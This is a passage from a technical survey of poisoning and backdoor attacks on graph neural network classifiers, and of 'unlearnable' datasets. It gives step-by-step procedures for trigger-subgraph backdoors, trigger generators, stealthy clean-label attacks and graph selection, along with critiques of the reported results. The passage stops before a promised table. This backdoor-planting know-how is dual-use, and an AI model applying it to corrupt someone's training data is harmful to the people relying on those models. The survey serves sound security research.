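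As of December 2026, no later published attack seems to train a reinforcement-learning agent to poison a graph classifier, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 experiment on real data. The survey by Darvariu and colleagues lists three reinforcement-learning attacks on GNNs (RL-S2V, NIPA and ReWatt) but leaves out the 2021 study. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a paper on provable defences, cites reinforcement learning as a way to design evasion attacks, but its examples of poisoning use gradients and meta-learning.

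Researchers have continued to use reinforcement learning against node classifiers. The agent in *Top K Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Attacks on Heterogeneous Graph Node Classification* (2024) also learns with REINFORCE. It edits graphs with several node types, and its reward increases with the change in the classifier's output. TIRBA, the node-injection agent of Lan and Yuan, can query a fully trained classifier only a limited number of times. Neither method requires retraining a model.

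Most poisoning attacks on graph classifiers plant triggers, and they choose the graphs and edits without reinforcement learning. Khan and colleagues inject a subgraph, much as Dineen and colleagues did, but without a learning agent. They note that most work on graph backdoors still concerns node classification. *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning* (Wang et al., 2025) returns to the question the 2021 agent tried to answer, which graphs to alter. Wang et al. choose them by tracking which poisoned graphs the model forgets during training, and they tested the method on four real datasets, including PROTEINS and NCI1.

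## Planting a trigger subgraph in the training graphs

The agents in the last section searched for edits to a few training graphs that would make the model mislabel clean test graphs. A backdoor attacker plants the same subgraph, called a trigger, in some of the training graphs and in the test graph. Ordinary training on the poisoned graphs teaches the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label, so the attacker can draw the trigger at random instead of searching for it.

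### Why a random pattern is enough

Take a simplified classifier that gives each graph the score

$$s(G) = w^\top h_G + v\, z(G)$$

where $h_G$ is the readout, $w$ and $v$ are weights, and $z(G)$ is 1 if the graph contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier turns the score into a probability $q = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ for the attacker's label. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a graph with that label raises $v$ by $\alpha(1-q)\,z(G)$. Clean graphs have $z = 0$ and never change $v$. Poisoned graphs have $z = 1$ and the attacker's label, so every one of them pushes $v$ up.

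Suppose the attacker's label is "genuine", and a fake account scores −2.2 without the trigger, which gives "genuine" a probability of 0.1. The attacker plants the trigger in its graph and changes the label to "genuine". The first update raises $v$ by $0.9\alpha$. Once $v$ reaches 4.4, the score with the trigger is +2.2 and the probability is 0.9, while a fake account without the trigger still scores −2.2. A few poisoned graphs are enough because no other training graph lowers $v$.

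A real network isn't given $z$, so it has to learn to detect the trigger using weights that it also uses for clean graphs. This probably explains part of the small loss in clean accuracy. The trigger should also be rare, because clean graphs that contain it but have other labels push $v$ down.

### A fixed random subgraph

The attack by Zhang and colleagues in 2020 relies on this effect. It rewires randomly chosen nodes of a training graph into a trigger and changes the graph's label. The attacker draws the trigger once, as a random subgraph with $t$ nodes, joining each pair of nodes with probability $\rho$. A complete subgraph, with every pair joined, would be a more distinctive trigger but easier for a defender to search for.

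By default, the trigger size $t$ was 20% of the dataset's average number of nodes and the density $\rho$ was 0.8. The default poisoning rate was 5%, which meant altering 22 training graphs for Bitcoin transactions, 49 for Twitter accounts and 166 for COLLAB. The researchers drew these graphs from all classes, so about half of the 49 Twitter graphs must already have had the label "genuine", and the attack changed only about 25 labels.

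The table separates the effect of poisoning from that of editing the test graph. Success is the percentage of test graphs from other classes that the classifier assigns the target label.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger size (nodes) | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Clean accuracy before and after poisoning (%) | 73, 70 | 71, 69 | 78, 75 |
| Success with no trigger anywhere (%) | 40 | 19 | 25 |
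| Trigger in training graphs only (%) | 45 | 28 | 37 |
| Trigger in test graphs only (%) | 51 | 24 | 52 |
| Trigger in both (%) | 78 | 82 | 75 |

On COLLAB, planting the trigger in the test graphs raised the attack success rate from 25% to 52% even on a clean model, because rewiring 15 nodes disturbs the graph and the model tends to predict the largest class, which was the target. Poisoning added another 23 points. On Twitter, poisoning added 58 points, the clearest evidence of a backdoor among the three datasets. Enlarging the Twitter trigger to 30% of the average graph size raised the success rate to 90% but lowered clean accuracy by 3 points.

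The trigger changes Twitter graphs moderately. The average Twitter graph has edges between 52% of its node pairs. Replacing the connections among 13 nodes therefore changes about 38 of their 78 pairs, or 2% of all pairs in a 63-node graph.

The trigger's exact pattern hardly affected the success rate on Twitter, which was 82% with a fixed trigger and 81% when the researchers drew a new random trigger for every poisoned graph and every test graph. They suggest that the random triggers may be identical apart from the order of the nodes. But two random triggers with 13 nodes and density 0.8 have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching in this way, so the model must have learned a looser pattern, such as a group of nodes with unusually many connections among them.

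Position mattered much more on Twitter than on Bitcoin and COLLAB, where the four strategies differed by at most 5 points. On Twitter, placing the trigger on random nodes gave 82%, on the nodes with the most neighbours 68%, on those with the fewest 55%, and on the most densely connected group 28%, hardly above the clean baseline. A densely connected group probably looks much the same after the attacker replaces its edges with a dense trigger.

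Other results fit the idea that the trigger should be rare. Triggers generated by two models that imitate natural networks worked less well than purely random ones. In an experiment on thinned-out Twitter graphs, the success rate dipped when the graphs' average density equalled the trigger's.

### Triggers shaped to each graph

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed pattern with a generator, a small neural network that designs a trigger for each graph. The attack, GTA, assumes a stronger attacker, who tampers with the weights of a pretrained GNN that other people will download and has a small sample of data from their task. The user then adds a classifier and fine-tunes the system.

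The generator uses the features and surroundings of a small group of nodes to compute a vector for each node. It multiplies each vector by a learned matrix and joins two nodes if the cosine similarity of their multiplied vectors is at least 0.5. A second learned function produces new features for the nodes. The attacker then replaces the original group with the generated subgraph.

Training the generator is another bilevel problem:

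$$g^* = \arg\min_g \; \ell_{\text{atk}}\left(\theta^*(g), g\right), \qquad \theta^*(g) = \arg\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{ret}}(\theta, g)$$

The attack loss $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is the distance between the readouts of triggered graphs and those of genuine target-class graphs. The retention loss $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ is the distance between the new model's readouts for clean graphs and the original model's. Neither loss requires knowledge of the user's classifier. The attack approximates the solution with a loop:

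1. Pick a random group of nodes to replace in each graph outside the target class.
2. Take one or more gradient steps on the model's weights to lower $\ell_{\text{ret}}$.
3. Compute where one further step on the weights would lead, and move the generator in the direction that lowers $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ there.
4. In each graph, find the group of nodes that needs the fewest edge changes to become the current trigger.
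5. Return to step 2. Every 20 rounds or so, replace the weights with those of a fully trained model, because the estimate drifts.

Step 3 is similar to the meta-gradient but takes less compute, because it unrolls one training step instead of 100. As written in the paper, $\ell_{\text{ret}}$ does not contain the trigger, and the original weights already make it zero, so step 2 alone would never put a backdoor into the model. The full retraining in step 5 presumably includes triggered graphs.

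Xi and colleagues compared GTA with two triggers that are the same for every graph: a complete subgraph with optimised features, and a subgraph with optimised edges and features. In one test, the attacker had a model pretrained on toxicity data and 1% of the AIDS dataset (about 20 molecules). The success rates were 89.4% for the complete subgraph, 95.5% for the subgraph with optimised edges and 98.0% for GTA, and each attack reduced clean accuracy by less than 2 points. With the two datasets swapped, the rates were 80.2%, 85.5% and 99.8%, in the same order.

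Neither of these baselines is the random subgraph of 2020. Two later groups compared GTA with that subgraph, running both as ordinary data poisoning and using them as baselines for each group's new attack. *Stealthy Yet Effective* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) poisoned 5% of the training graphs with four-node triggers. Wang et al. poisoned 10% and kept each attack's original settings. The table gives the success rates (%) against a standard GNN. All the datasets except PROTEINS and ENZYMES consist of molecules.

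| Dataset | Random subgraph, 5% | GTA, 5% | Random subgraph, 10% | GTA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 51.5 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 82.1 |
| ENZYMES | 26.1 | 95.3 | 52.5 | 69.5 |
| AIDS | 85.4 | 93.2 | – | – |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 63.6 | 99.4 | – | – |
| NCI1 | – | – | 72.9 | 96.1 |
| Mutagenicity | – | – | 77.0 | 89.7 |

GTA did best in every comparison, but its margin on ENZYMES was 69 points in one study and 17 in the other, so its advantage depends heavily on the setup. The success rates also lack the clean baseline that Zhang and colleagues reported. On FRANKENSTEIN, the clean network labels only 61% of the graphs correctly, and always guessing the larger class would get 55%. Some of the random subgraph's 64% success rate on that dataset must therefore be ordinary error.

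Learning the trigger added less than three minutes to training on the 4,337 graphs of FRANKENSTEIN. Wang and colleagues measured 210 seconds with the random subgraph and 376 seconds with GTA on a consumer graphics card.

### Keeping the original labels

Both attacks change labels, which an attacker often can't do. A clean-label attack instead puts the trigger into graphs that already belong to the target class. In the simplified classifier, this attack is weak because the model can predict those labels without the trigger, and so learns little about it. If the model gives such a graph a probability of 0.95 for its correct label, the push on $v$ is $0.05\alpha$, an eighteenth of the push from the relabelled fake account.

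Wang and colleagues tested five older attacks on the AIDS molecules, with and without label changes. One rewires the nodes that matter least to the model's prediction. Two others plant a motif (a small pattern such as a triangle or a square), either the rarest or the most common in the dataset.

| Trigger | Success with changed labels (%) | Success with original labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 85.4 | 37.1 |
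| Rewired unimportant nodes | 85.5 | 57.6 |
| GTA | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| Rarest motif | 92.7 | 84.4 |
| Most common motif | 56.1 | 1.8 |

The common motif fails completely with the original labels, as expected if clean graphs keep lowering the weight the model gives it. GTA remains almost as successful. Its generator is designed to push triggered graphs towards the target class, so its triggers may fool even a model that has learned little about them, much as an evasion attack would. Testing a clean model on graphs containing the triggers would show how much of the success comes from the poisoning, but Wang and colleagues do not report this test for any of the attacks.

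GTA does much worse with original labels in node classification. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) measured success rates on the Pubmed citation network of 38% for GTA and 22% to 71% for three other attacks. Tripling the number of poisoned nodes changed each rate by less than a percentage point. They found that the trained models' predictions depended mostly on the poisoned nodes' genuine neighbours and little on the triggers. Their own attack, BA-Logic, trains its generator to make the trigger important to the prediction, and plants it in target-class nodes that a clean model classifies with low confidence.

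DPSBA, the attack that Wang and colleagues propose for graph classification, also poisons uncertain examples. It further aims to make the triggers look ordinary.

1. Train a surrogate model on clean data and pick the target-class graphs to which it gives the lowest probability of belonging there.
2. In each of them, take the eight nodes with the most neighbours, remove each in turn, and keep the four whose removal changes the surrogate's output most.
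3. Let two small networks rewire these four nodes and rewrite their features. The first outputs a number for each possible edge and keeps the edges above 0.5. The gradient passes through as if no rounding had happened.
4. Train two discriminators to tell altered graphs from clean ones, one by structure and one by features, while the generators learn to fool them.
5. Fine-tune the surrogate on the poisoned data and repeat steps 3 and 4.

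For an altered graph $G'$ and target label $y_t$, the structure generator minimises

$$-\log f(G')_{y_t} + \alpha \log\left(1 - D(G')\right)$$

where $f$ is the surrogate, $D(G')$ is the discriminator's probability that the graph is clean, and $\alpha$ sets how much an ordinary appearance counts. The feature generator has a loss of the same form.

On AIDS, DPSBA succeeded 94.8% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues also measured how often an anomaly detector scored a triggered graph as more anomalous than a clean one, where 50% is chance. It did so 73% of the time for DPSBA and 99% for GTA with changed labels. On PROTEINS, DPSBA succeeded 73.9% of the time, about as often as GTA, and the detector's rate was 60% for DPSBA and 78% for GTA.

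Making the attack harder to detect makes it somewhat less effective. Without the discriminators, the success rate on PROTEINS was 90.9% instead of 73.9%, but the detector's score rose to 90%. The discriminators also work better against some detectors than others, and one detector still scored 87% on AIDS.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPSBA also needs enough target-class graphs. Half of the AIDS dataset is used for training, including about 200 of its 400 target-class molecules. If the 5% poisoning rate refers to the whole training set of 1,000, the attacker alters 50 of those 200. An attacker who contributes a few graphs to a shared collection wouldn't have that much control over one class.

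### Triggers without a planted subgraph

Wang et al. use data augmentations as triggers instead of planting a subgraph. These are small, systematic changes that developers often make to training graphs to add variety. The attacker applies the same rule to every poisoned graph and changes the graph's label. The first version of the rule considers the two pairs of nodes with the most similar features and the two pairs with the least similar. It adds edges within the most similar pairs and deletes edges within the least similar. The second version deletes edges between nodes with few neighbours, and the third blanks out the less important features of such nodes.

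With 10% of the training graphs poisoned, the edge-deletion trigger had success rates of 95.8% on PROTEINS, 98.3% on NCI1, 96.6% on Mutagenicity and 79.7% on ENZYMES. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 0.8 points, or one of the 120 test graphs in ENZYMES. The similarity trigger succeeded about as often but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.8 points. Feature blanking was the weakest of the three but still succeeded 93% of the time on PROTEINS. Random edge edits succeeded only 51% to 78% of the time, presumably because they give the model no consistent pattern to learn.

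Edge deletion is not a subtle edit. The probability of deleting an edge is

$$p = 0.8 \cdot \frac{s_{\max} - s}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

where $s$ is the logarithm of the average number of neighbours at the edge's two ends, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are its extremes in the graph. Suppose these averages range from 1.5 to 3 in a molecule. A bond with an average of 1.5 disappears with probability 0.8, and a bond between two atoms with two neighbours each disappears with probability 0.47. Such a molecule would probably fall into several pieces. Wang et al. argue that planted subgraphs are easy to detect, but they ran no detector on their own triggers.

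*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ABARC, an attack that changes only node features. It picks a fixed share of each graph's nodes at random, so the trigger grows with the graph. It sets each feature of these nodes to the graph's average plus an offset, and makes the offset as large as three constraints allow. The altered features must stay similar to the original ones (measured by cosine similarity), lie within the range found in the graph, and be of the right type, so that an atomic number remains a whole number.

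Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a molecule of ten atoms, each described by its atomic number, its valence and two coordinates. The attack picks two atoms and gives both the features (6, 1, 15.64, 9.03). The similarity to the original is 0.7033, just above the minimum of 0.7. Each number is plausible by itself, but the two atoms now have the same position. Constraints on single features can't rule out impossible combinations like this, though a simple check would catch this one.

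The attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time against a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes a vote. But the attack needs node features it can edit, and in many social network datasets the only feature is a node's number of neighbours, which changes only when edges are added or removed.

### Several triggers in one model

All of these attacks have a single target label. In January 2026, Khan and colleagues planted several triggers at once, each with its own target label. Every trigger is a random subgraph, as in 2020, but with random node features where the dataset has features. The attacker adds the trigger as new nodes, connected to the graph by a single edge, instead of rewiring existing nodes.

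The table compares injection and replacement for three triggers. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are image datasets converted to graphs, with image patches as nodes. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Replacement: success of the three triggers | Replacement: accuracy afterwards | Injection: lowest success | Injection: accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 2.5, 21.9, 78.1 | 18.1 | 99.8 | 90.5 |
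| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 99.3, 99.0, 99.5 | 51.7 | 99.9 | 51.8 |
| ENZYMES | 59.2 | 19.8, 14.0, 75.5 | 25.0 | 89.0 | 55.8 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 49.6 | 58.5, 87.0, 57.1 | 48.7 | 98.7 | 49.1 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 56.6 | 64.0, 82.3, 37.4 | 56.5 | 96.4 | 56.3 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the failures of replacement to interference between the triggers and damage to the host graphs. On MNIST, the three success rates add up to 102.5%, about what we would expect if the model gave the same mixture of the three target labels regardless of the trigger. But replacement worked well on CIFAR-10, and MNIST accuracy fell from 91% to 18%, much more than the 2 or 3 points lost with one trigger in 2020. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers implemented or trained the replacement attack.

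With injection, the attack could use ten triggers, one for each class of CIFAR-10. The average success rate stayed at 99.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The stated poisoning rate of 5% is per trigger and applies to every class except that trigger's target. Three triggers therefore require poisoned graphs equal to 13.5% of the training set, and ten require 45%.

The success rates are also slightly inflated, because Khan and colleagues planted each trigger in every test graph, including those already in the target class. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, a rate of 89% could mean 87% on graphs from the other five.

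The random features probably account for most of the attack's success on the image datasets. Triggers of 2% of the average graph, or two to three nodes, still succeeded at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. There are only four different graphs with three nodes, so structure alone could hardly distinguish three such triggers. On the Reddit threads, which have no node features, the attack worked only for certain combinations of trigger size and density. The researchers chose the density by cross-validation, a small search that an attacker would have to run on a surrogate model.

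The triggers should also be easy to find. The default trigger in CIFAR-10 is a cluster of about 24 nodes with edges between 80% of the node pairs, and a single edge connects it to the rest of the graph. Khan and colleagues tested two defences, but neither looks for unusual subgraphs.

### Choosing which graphs to poison

A random trigger works without a search, but its success also depends on which graphs receive it. DPSBA picks the target-class graphs that a clean model is least sure about, which takes one training run. This choice raised the success rate by about 3 points on both PROTEINS and AIDS.

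Wang et al. use more training runs and a different signal, forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the model gives a poisoned graph the attacker's label after one epoch and a different label after the next. Counting the attacker's label as right, a graph whose predictions over five epochs are right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two forgetting events. In the simplified classifier, a graph that the model learns at once soon has $q$ near 1 and stops changing $v$, while a graph that it keeps forgetting has $q$ near 0.5 and continues to change $v$. On PROTEINS, 38% of the poisoned graphs had at least one forgetting event.

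The selection procedure works as follows.

1. Apply the trigger to every training graph to make a pool of candidates, and draw the allowed number at random. For PROTEINS, that is 83 of 835 graphs.
2. Train a model on the poisoned data, count each poisoned graph's forgetting events, and measure the attack success rate.
3. Drop the graphs with the fewest events, at first half of them, and replace them with random candidates from the pool.
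4. Repeat for 40 rounds. If the success rate has risen by more than 5 points, replace a smaller share in the next round. If it has fallen by more than 5 points, go back to the previous set. Otherwise replace a slightly larger share.
5. Keep the set with the highest success rate.

A poisoned graph that the model never learns has no forgetting events, so the procedure drops it along with the easy ones, even though it would have the most influence in the simplified classifier.

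With the similarity trigger and a standard GNN, the procedure raised the success rate over random choice from 87.6% to 94.7% on PROTEINS, from 88.9% to 97.6% on NCI1, from 89.2% to 97.4% on Mutagenicity and from 79.7% to 83.1% on ENZYMES. An earlier version, which always replaced the same share of graphs and never returned to an earlier set, gained 1 to 5 points. The comparison favours selection, because selection keeps the best of 40 sets while random choice apparently uses only one. Wang et al. don't specify which graphs they used to measure success during the search. If they used the PROTEINS validation set, which has 56 graphs, a change of 5 points is only one or two graphs.

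The 2021 agent of Dineen and colleagues also decided which training graphs to alter, and its random baseline had the same handicap. Its search and the one based on forgetting events need similar amounts of computation. The agent retrained the classifier 1,750 times for one epoch each, while the forgetting-event search runs 40 rounds of up to 100 epochs, which is at most 4,000 epochs and fewer with early stopping. The agent got only one number from each training run, the fall in accuracy on 30 test graphs, and needed many episodes to learn which of its ten choices had caused it. Forgetting events give a separate count for each poisoned graph, so one run on PROTEINS scores 83 graphs.

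However, forgetting events can't replace the agent's reward in an untargeted attack. They measure how hard each poisoned graph is for the model to fit, but not whether that graph makes the model mislabel clean ones. In principle, the agent can work with any goal the attacker can measure.

An agent might do better at choosing graphs for a backdoor than it did in 2021, because its reward could be the attack success rate. On Twitter, poisoning changed the success rate far more than clean accuracy, so changes in the success rate are much easier to distinguish from noise. No published experiment seems to have tested this. An agent would have limited room to improve on random choice, which already reached success rates of 80% to 89% on the four datasets of Wang et al.

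## Altering a whole training set so that models learn the wrong patterns

A backdoor attacker can usually alter only a few training graphs, but an owner who wants to make a dataset unlearnable can alter every graph before publishing the dataset, giving each one an easily learned pattern that predicts its label. Clean test graphs won't contain these patterns.

The idea of making data unlearnable in this way comes from image classification. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed error-minimising noise, small pixel changes chosen to lower the training loss. GraphCloak (2023) applied the idea to graph classification. In these papers, the data owner is the defender and the unauthorised trainer is the attacker, although technically the owner carries out a clean-label poisoning attack.

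### Why an easier training set gives a worse model

It may seem odd that lowering the training loss harms a model. Suppose the owner of a set of molecules plants the same small subgraph in every mutagenic one, and a classifier scores each molecule by

$$s = w\,x + v\,z + b$$

where $x$ is the real chemical evidence, $z$ is 1 if the subgraph is present and 0 if it isn't, and $w$, $v$ and $b$ are learned. A positive score means "mutagenic". Training can reach $v = 8$ and $b = -4$ within a few steps because $z$ predicts the label perfectly. Mutagenic molecules then score about +4 and the others about −4, so the model gives every training molecule its correct label with a probability of about 98%.

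As with the backdoor classifier, the updates shrink as the model becomes more confident. The updates to $w$ are now about a twenty-fifth of their initial size, so the model almost stops learning chemistry. Clean test molecules have $z = 0$ and score about −4 whatever their chemistry, so the model classifies them all as harmless.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for such shortcuts in the noise that four existing image methods produce. A linear classifier fitted at least 91.5% of the labels when given only the noise, compared with 49.9% when given the clean images. One of the four methods used noise designed to raise the loss of a trained model, and even that noise contained an almost linear shortcut. Yu and colleagues then generated linearly separable noise without optimisation. It did as much damage as the optimised noise and took seconds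 instead of dozens of hours to make for the ImageNet dataset.

A more direct test is to add the noise made for one training image to an unrelated test image. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, found that a network trained on their noisy images predicted the noise's label 96% of the time. For one older method the figure was only 18%, so a learned link between noise and label does not explain every kind of unlearnable data. GraphCloak's evaluation includes no equivalent test, such as planting one class's subgraph in another class's test graphs.

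### Three ways to alter a graph

GraphCloak's first method flips the edges whose gradients predict the largest drop in training loss (see the section on gradient methods). Its second method changes node features, and its third plants a subgraph.

The feature method handles categories such as atom types. It treats a node's category vector as continuous numbers, takes four gradient steps of size 0.025 to lower the loss, converts the results into probabilities, and uses them to draw the node's new category at random. For a carbon atom in a dataset with seven atom types, the vector starts with 1 for carbon and 0 for the rest. If the steps raise the value for nitrogen and lower all the others, the vector ends with 0.9 for carbon, 0.1 for nitrogen and −0.1 for each of the other five types. The published formula multiplies these numbers by 5 before exponentiating, which gives carbon a probability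 of 95.1%, nitrogen 1.7% and the other five types together 3.2%. When the atom does change, it is about twice as likely to become one of the five types whose values were lowered as to become nitrogen.

The third method needs no gradients or surrogate model. For each class, the owner generates one random subgraph, joining each pair of nodes with probability 0.6. In every graph of that class, the owner then replaces randomly chosen nodes and their features with this subgraph. The method resembles the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues, except that each class has its own trigger, the labels stay the same, and nobody adds a trigger at test time.

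All three methods are supposed to share the same edge-flip budget, which allows seven changes to an average PROTEINS graph (39 nodes and 73 edges). GraphCloak's formula counts a subgraph of $n$ nodes as up to $n(n-1) + 2n$ changes, so seven changes allow only two nodes. But Liu, Fan and colleagues report that five nodes worked well across settings, and they appear to have used five throughout, which the formula counts as up to 30 changes. On datasets of small graphs, the class subgraphs therefore probably had several times the budget of the other two methods.

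### What GraphCloak achieved

The experiments covered six datasets (MUTAG, ENZYMES, PROTEINS, IMDB-BINARY, IMDB-MULTI and COLLAB) and four architectures, each with three rounds of message passing and vectors of 32 numbers. The architectures were GIN; the graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a weighted average over neighbours; the graph attention network (GAT), which learns those weights; and GraphSAGE, which processes a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors. The researchers repeated every experiment three times. The random baseline flips randomly chosen edges within the budget.

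The table gives accuracy (%) on clean test graphs for some of the 24 combinations.

| Model and dataset | Clean training | Random edge flips | Optimised edge flips | Optimised features | Class subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, COLLAB | 84.73 | 79.23 | 77.50 | 66.90 | 61.60 |
| GCN, PROTEINS | 71.45 | 68.76 | 66.67 | 68.91 | 40.96 |
| GCN, MUTAG | 83.33 | 84.21 | 80.70 | 83.33 | 35.96 |
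| GIN, COLLAB | 73.80 | 73.00 | 73.26 | 61.80 | 47.20 |
| GIN, PROTEINS | 69.06 | 65.02 | 69.81 | 70.40 | 45.14 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 87.72 | 65.79 | 74.56 | 85.09 | 35.96 |
| GraphSAGE, COLLAB | 77.83 | 65.73 | 63.00 | 30.07 | 52.17 |

For GCN on COLLAB, random flips caused about three quarters of the damage of optimised flips. The remaining 1.7-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the optimised result (2.0 points). Random flips did more damage than optimised ones in nine of the 24 combinations, including five of the six with GIN. If the researchers had reported only clean and poisoned accuracy, readers would have attributed a 13-point loss for GIN on MUTAG to the gradient search, although random flips caused a 22-point loss.

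That 22-point loss is suspect. The MUTAG figures fit a test set of 38 molecules, 25 of them in the larger class, and 25/38 is 65.79%. The standard deviation of zero over three repeats suggests that GIN gave every molecule the same label each time. The 35.96% for class subgraphs fits two runs with 13 correct answers and one with 15, so those models apparently gave nearly every molecule the rarer label, much like the toy classifier above. On PROTEINS, where about 40% of graphs belong to the smaller class, GCN's 40.96% looks like the same failure. A model that always answers "mutagenic" scores 66% and one that always answers "harmless" scores 34%, though neither can tell the two classes apart. Accuracy therefore exaggerates the difference between random flips and class subgraphs on MUTAG.

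Feature changes did more damage than random edge flips in all 12 combinations on social networks and all four on ENZYMES, but less in seven of the eight on MUTAG and PROTEINS. Random edge flips are also the wrong control for feature changes, since random feature changes might do as much damage. None of the ENZYMES comparisons mean much, because GCN labelled only 22.5% of clean test graphs correctly, compared with 16.7% for guessing among six classes, which left little accuracy for an attack to reduce.

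Class subgraphs, which repeat one random subgraph across a class, beat random flips in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. They are the most effective of the three methods and require no search. They work better because the repeated subgraph gives the network a consistent pattern to learn, which random flips do not. Agent and gradient methods for poisoning a whole dataset should therefore be compared with a random subgraph tied to the label as well as with random edits. Dineen and colleagues also inserted random subgraphs in 2021, but they drew a new one each time and altered at most ten graphs, so the network had no shortcut to learn.

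The class-subgraph method, which needs no search, is also the fastest. On COLLAB, it took 25 minutes, compared with about three hours for the feature changes and more than a day for optimising the edge flips. Even on MUTAG, which has 188 molecules, optimising the edge flips took 23 hours.

The results of edge optimisation also differ between two papers by the same group. *Unlearnable Graph* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2023), a two-page forerunner of GraphCloak, reported that optimised edge flips lowered accuracy on COLLAB from 77.33% to 42.47%, a fall of 35 points. In GraphCloak, the largest fall from edge flips on COLLAB was 15 points, with GraphSAGE. The later paper doesn't explain the difference.

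A small budget may help the unauthorised trainer. GraphSAGE was slightly more accurate on ENZYMES after training on the optimised flips (22.78% compared with 21.67%), and Liu, Fan and colleagues suggest that small changes act as data augmentation. They warn owners to keep the budget above a threshold but give no algorithm for finding it. The evidence for such a threshold is weak, because the differences on ENZYMES are well within the noise.

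### When some of the graphs stay clean

An owner may not control every graph that a trainer collects, so Liu, Fan and colleagues also tested altering only part of the training set. When they added class subgraphs to 80% of the IMDB-BINARY graphs, accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.17%, almost as low as the 61.83% that GCN reached when they altered every graph. The other two methods lost more of their effect when only some graphs were altered. The researchers acknowledge that a trainer could undo much of the protection by adding a small amount of clean data.

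Experiments on images help to explain why. Suppose the owner has altered a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean part and $g_u$ the gradient on the altered part. One training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean part by about

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\; g_c \cdot \left(\alpha\, g_u + (1-\alpha)\, g_c\right)$$

Liu, Chen and Zhang assume that the two gradients are perpendicular, which their measurements on image networks support. Then $g_c \cdot g_u = 0$ and the change is $-\eta(1-\alpha)\lVert g_c \rVert^2$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, each step reduces the loss on the clean data by a fifth as much as it would with no altered data, but the altered data never increases that loss.

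Their experiment supports this. A network trained on only 40% of the CIFAR-10 images, all clean, reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in altered form made almost no difference. Accuracy collapsed only when they altered more than 80% of the images, and it collapsed just as much when they left those images out instead. On this account, unlearnable data wastes the trainer's effort but does not damage what the model learns from clean data.

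The graph experiments lack a control model trained only on the clean graphs. If GraphCloak used 800 of the 1,000 IMDB-BINARY graphs for training, 160 of them were clean in the 80% experiment. If a GCN trained on just those 160 scored about 63%, the class subgraphs only made the other 640 graphs useless for training, whereas a score of 70% would mean that adding the altered graphs made the model worse. Clean and altered graphs may also be less likely to produce perpendicular gradients in a GNN with 32 numbers per node, because it has far fewer weights than an image network and the two kinds of graph have to share more of them.

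### Sparing one task or blocking them all

A chemist might want to publish molecules for one purpose and prevent their use for another. Liu, Fan and colleagues tested this on Tox21, a dataset with several toxicity labels per molecule. They altered the graphs to hide one label, then trained models to predict another that was nearly uncorrelated with it. With class subgraphs, GCN's accuracy fell from 76% to 37% on the hidden label and from 62.33% to 53% on the other. They had roughly balanced the two classes, so guessing gives about 50%, and the second drop, which they describe as relatively small, removed about three quarters of the model's margin over guessing. The alterations seem to have spoiled the data for both purposes.

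MUGEN, which Liu, Zhao and Liu introduced in September 2026, is designed to produce this spillover. A data owner often doesn't know whether others will use the data to classify whole graphs, classify nodes, or predict missing edges (link prediction). MUGEN changes only the node features to produce a single altered dataset meant to resist all three uses.

1. Train a surrogate GNN on the altered graphs, with one shared network that computes node vectors and a separate output layer for each task.
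2. Hold its weights fixed and change the node features to lower a combined loss. One part of this loss measures how tightly each class clusters, and the ordinary training loss can be added.
3. Repeat both steps for a set number of rounds.

For every pair of classes, the clustering loss is essentially

$$\frac{s_c + s_{c'}}{\lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert}$$

averaged over all pairs, where $\mu_c$ is the average vector of class $c$ and $s_c$ is the average distance of its members from $\mu_c$. If two classes each have a spread of 1 and their centres are 4 apart, the loss is 0.5. Moving the centres 8 apart halves it. The loss thus rewards exactly the separable shortcuts that Yu and colleagues found in image noise.

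MUGEN moves each continuous feature value by at most 0.2 standard deviations. For categorical features, it replaces GraphCloak's random draw with a search that uses the gradient only to rank possible changes, computes the exact loss for the most promising ones, and accepts a change only if the loss falls. Liu, Zhao and Liu found that 49.4% of the batch updates made by random drawing on MUTAG raised the loss they were meant to lower, which fits the carbon example above.

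With GIN on MUTAG, MUGEN's search lowered accuracy by 21.7 points, compared with 6.7 for random drawing and 5.0 for random category changes with the same budget. GraphCloak lacked this random-feature control. On a version of PROTEINS with continuous features, minimising the ordinary training loss alone raised GCN's accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered GIN's by 1.8. With the clustering loss, accuracy fell by 16.1 points for GCN and 17.0 for GIN.

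The next table shows graph classification results when the surrogate has the same architecture as the trainer's model. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, so a model that ignores a class scores badly. For the random baseline, the researchers changed categories at random or added Gaussian noise of matching variance.

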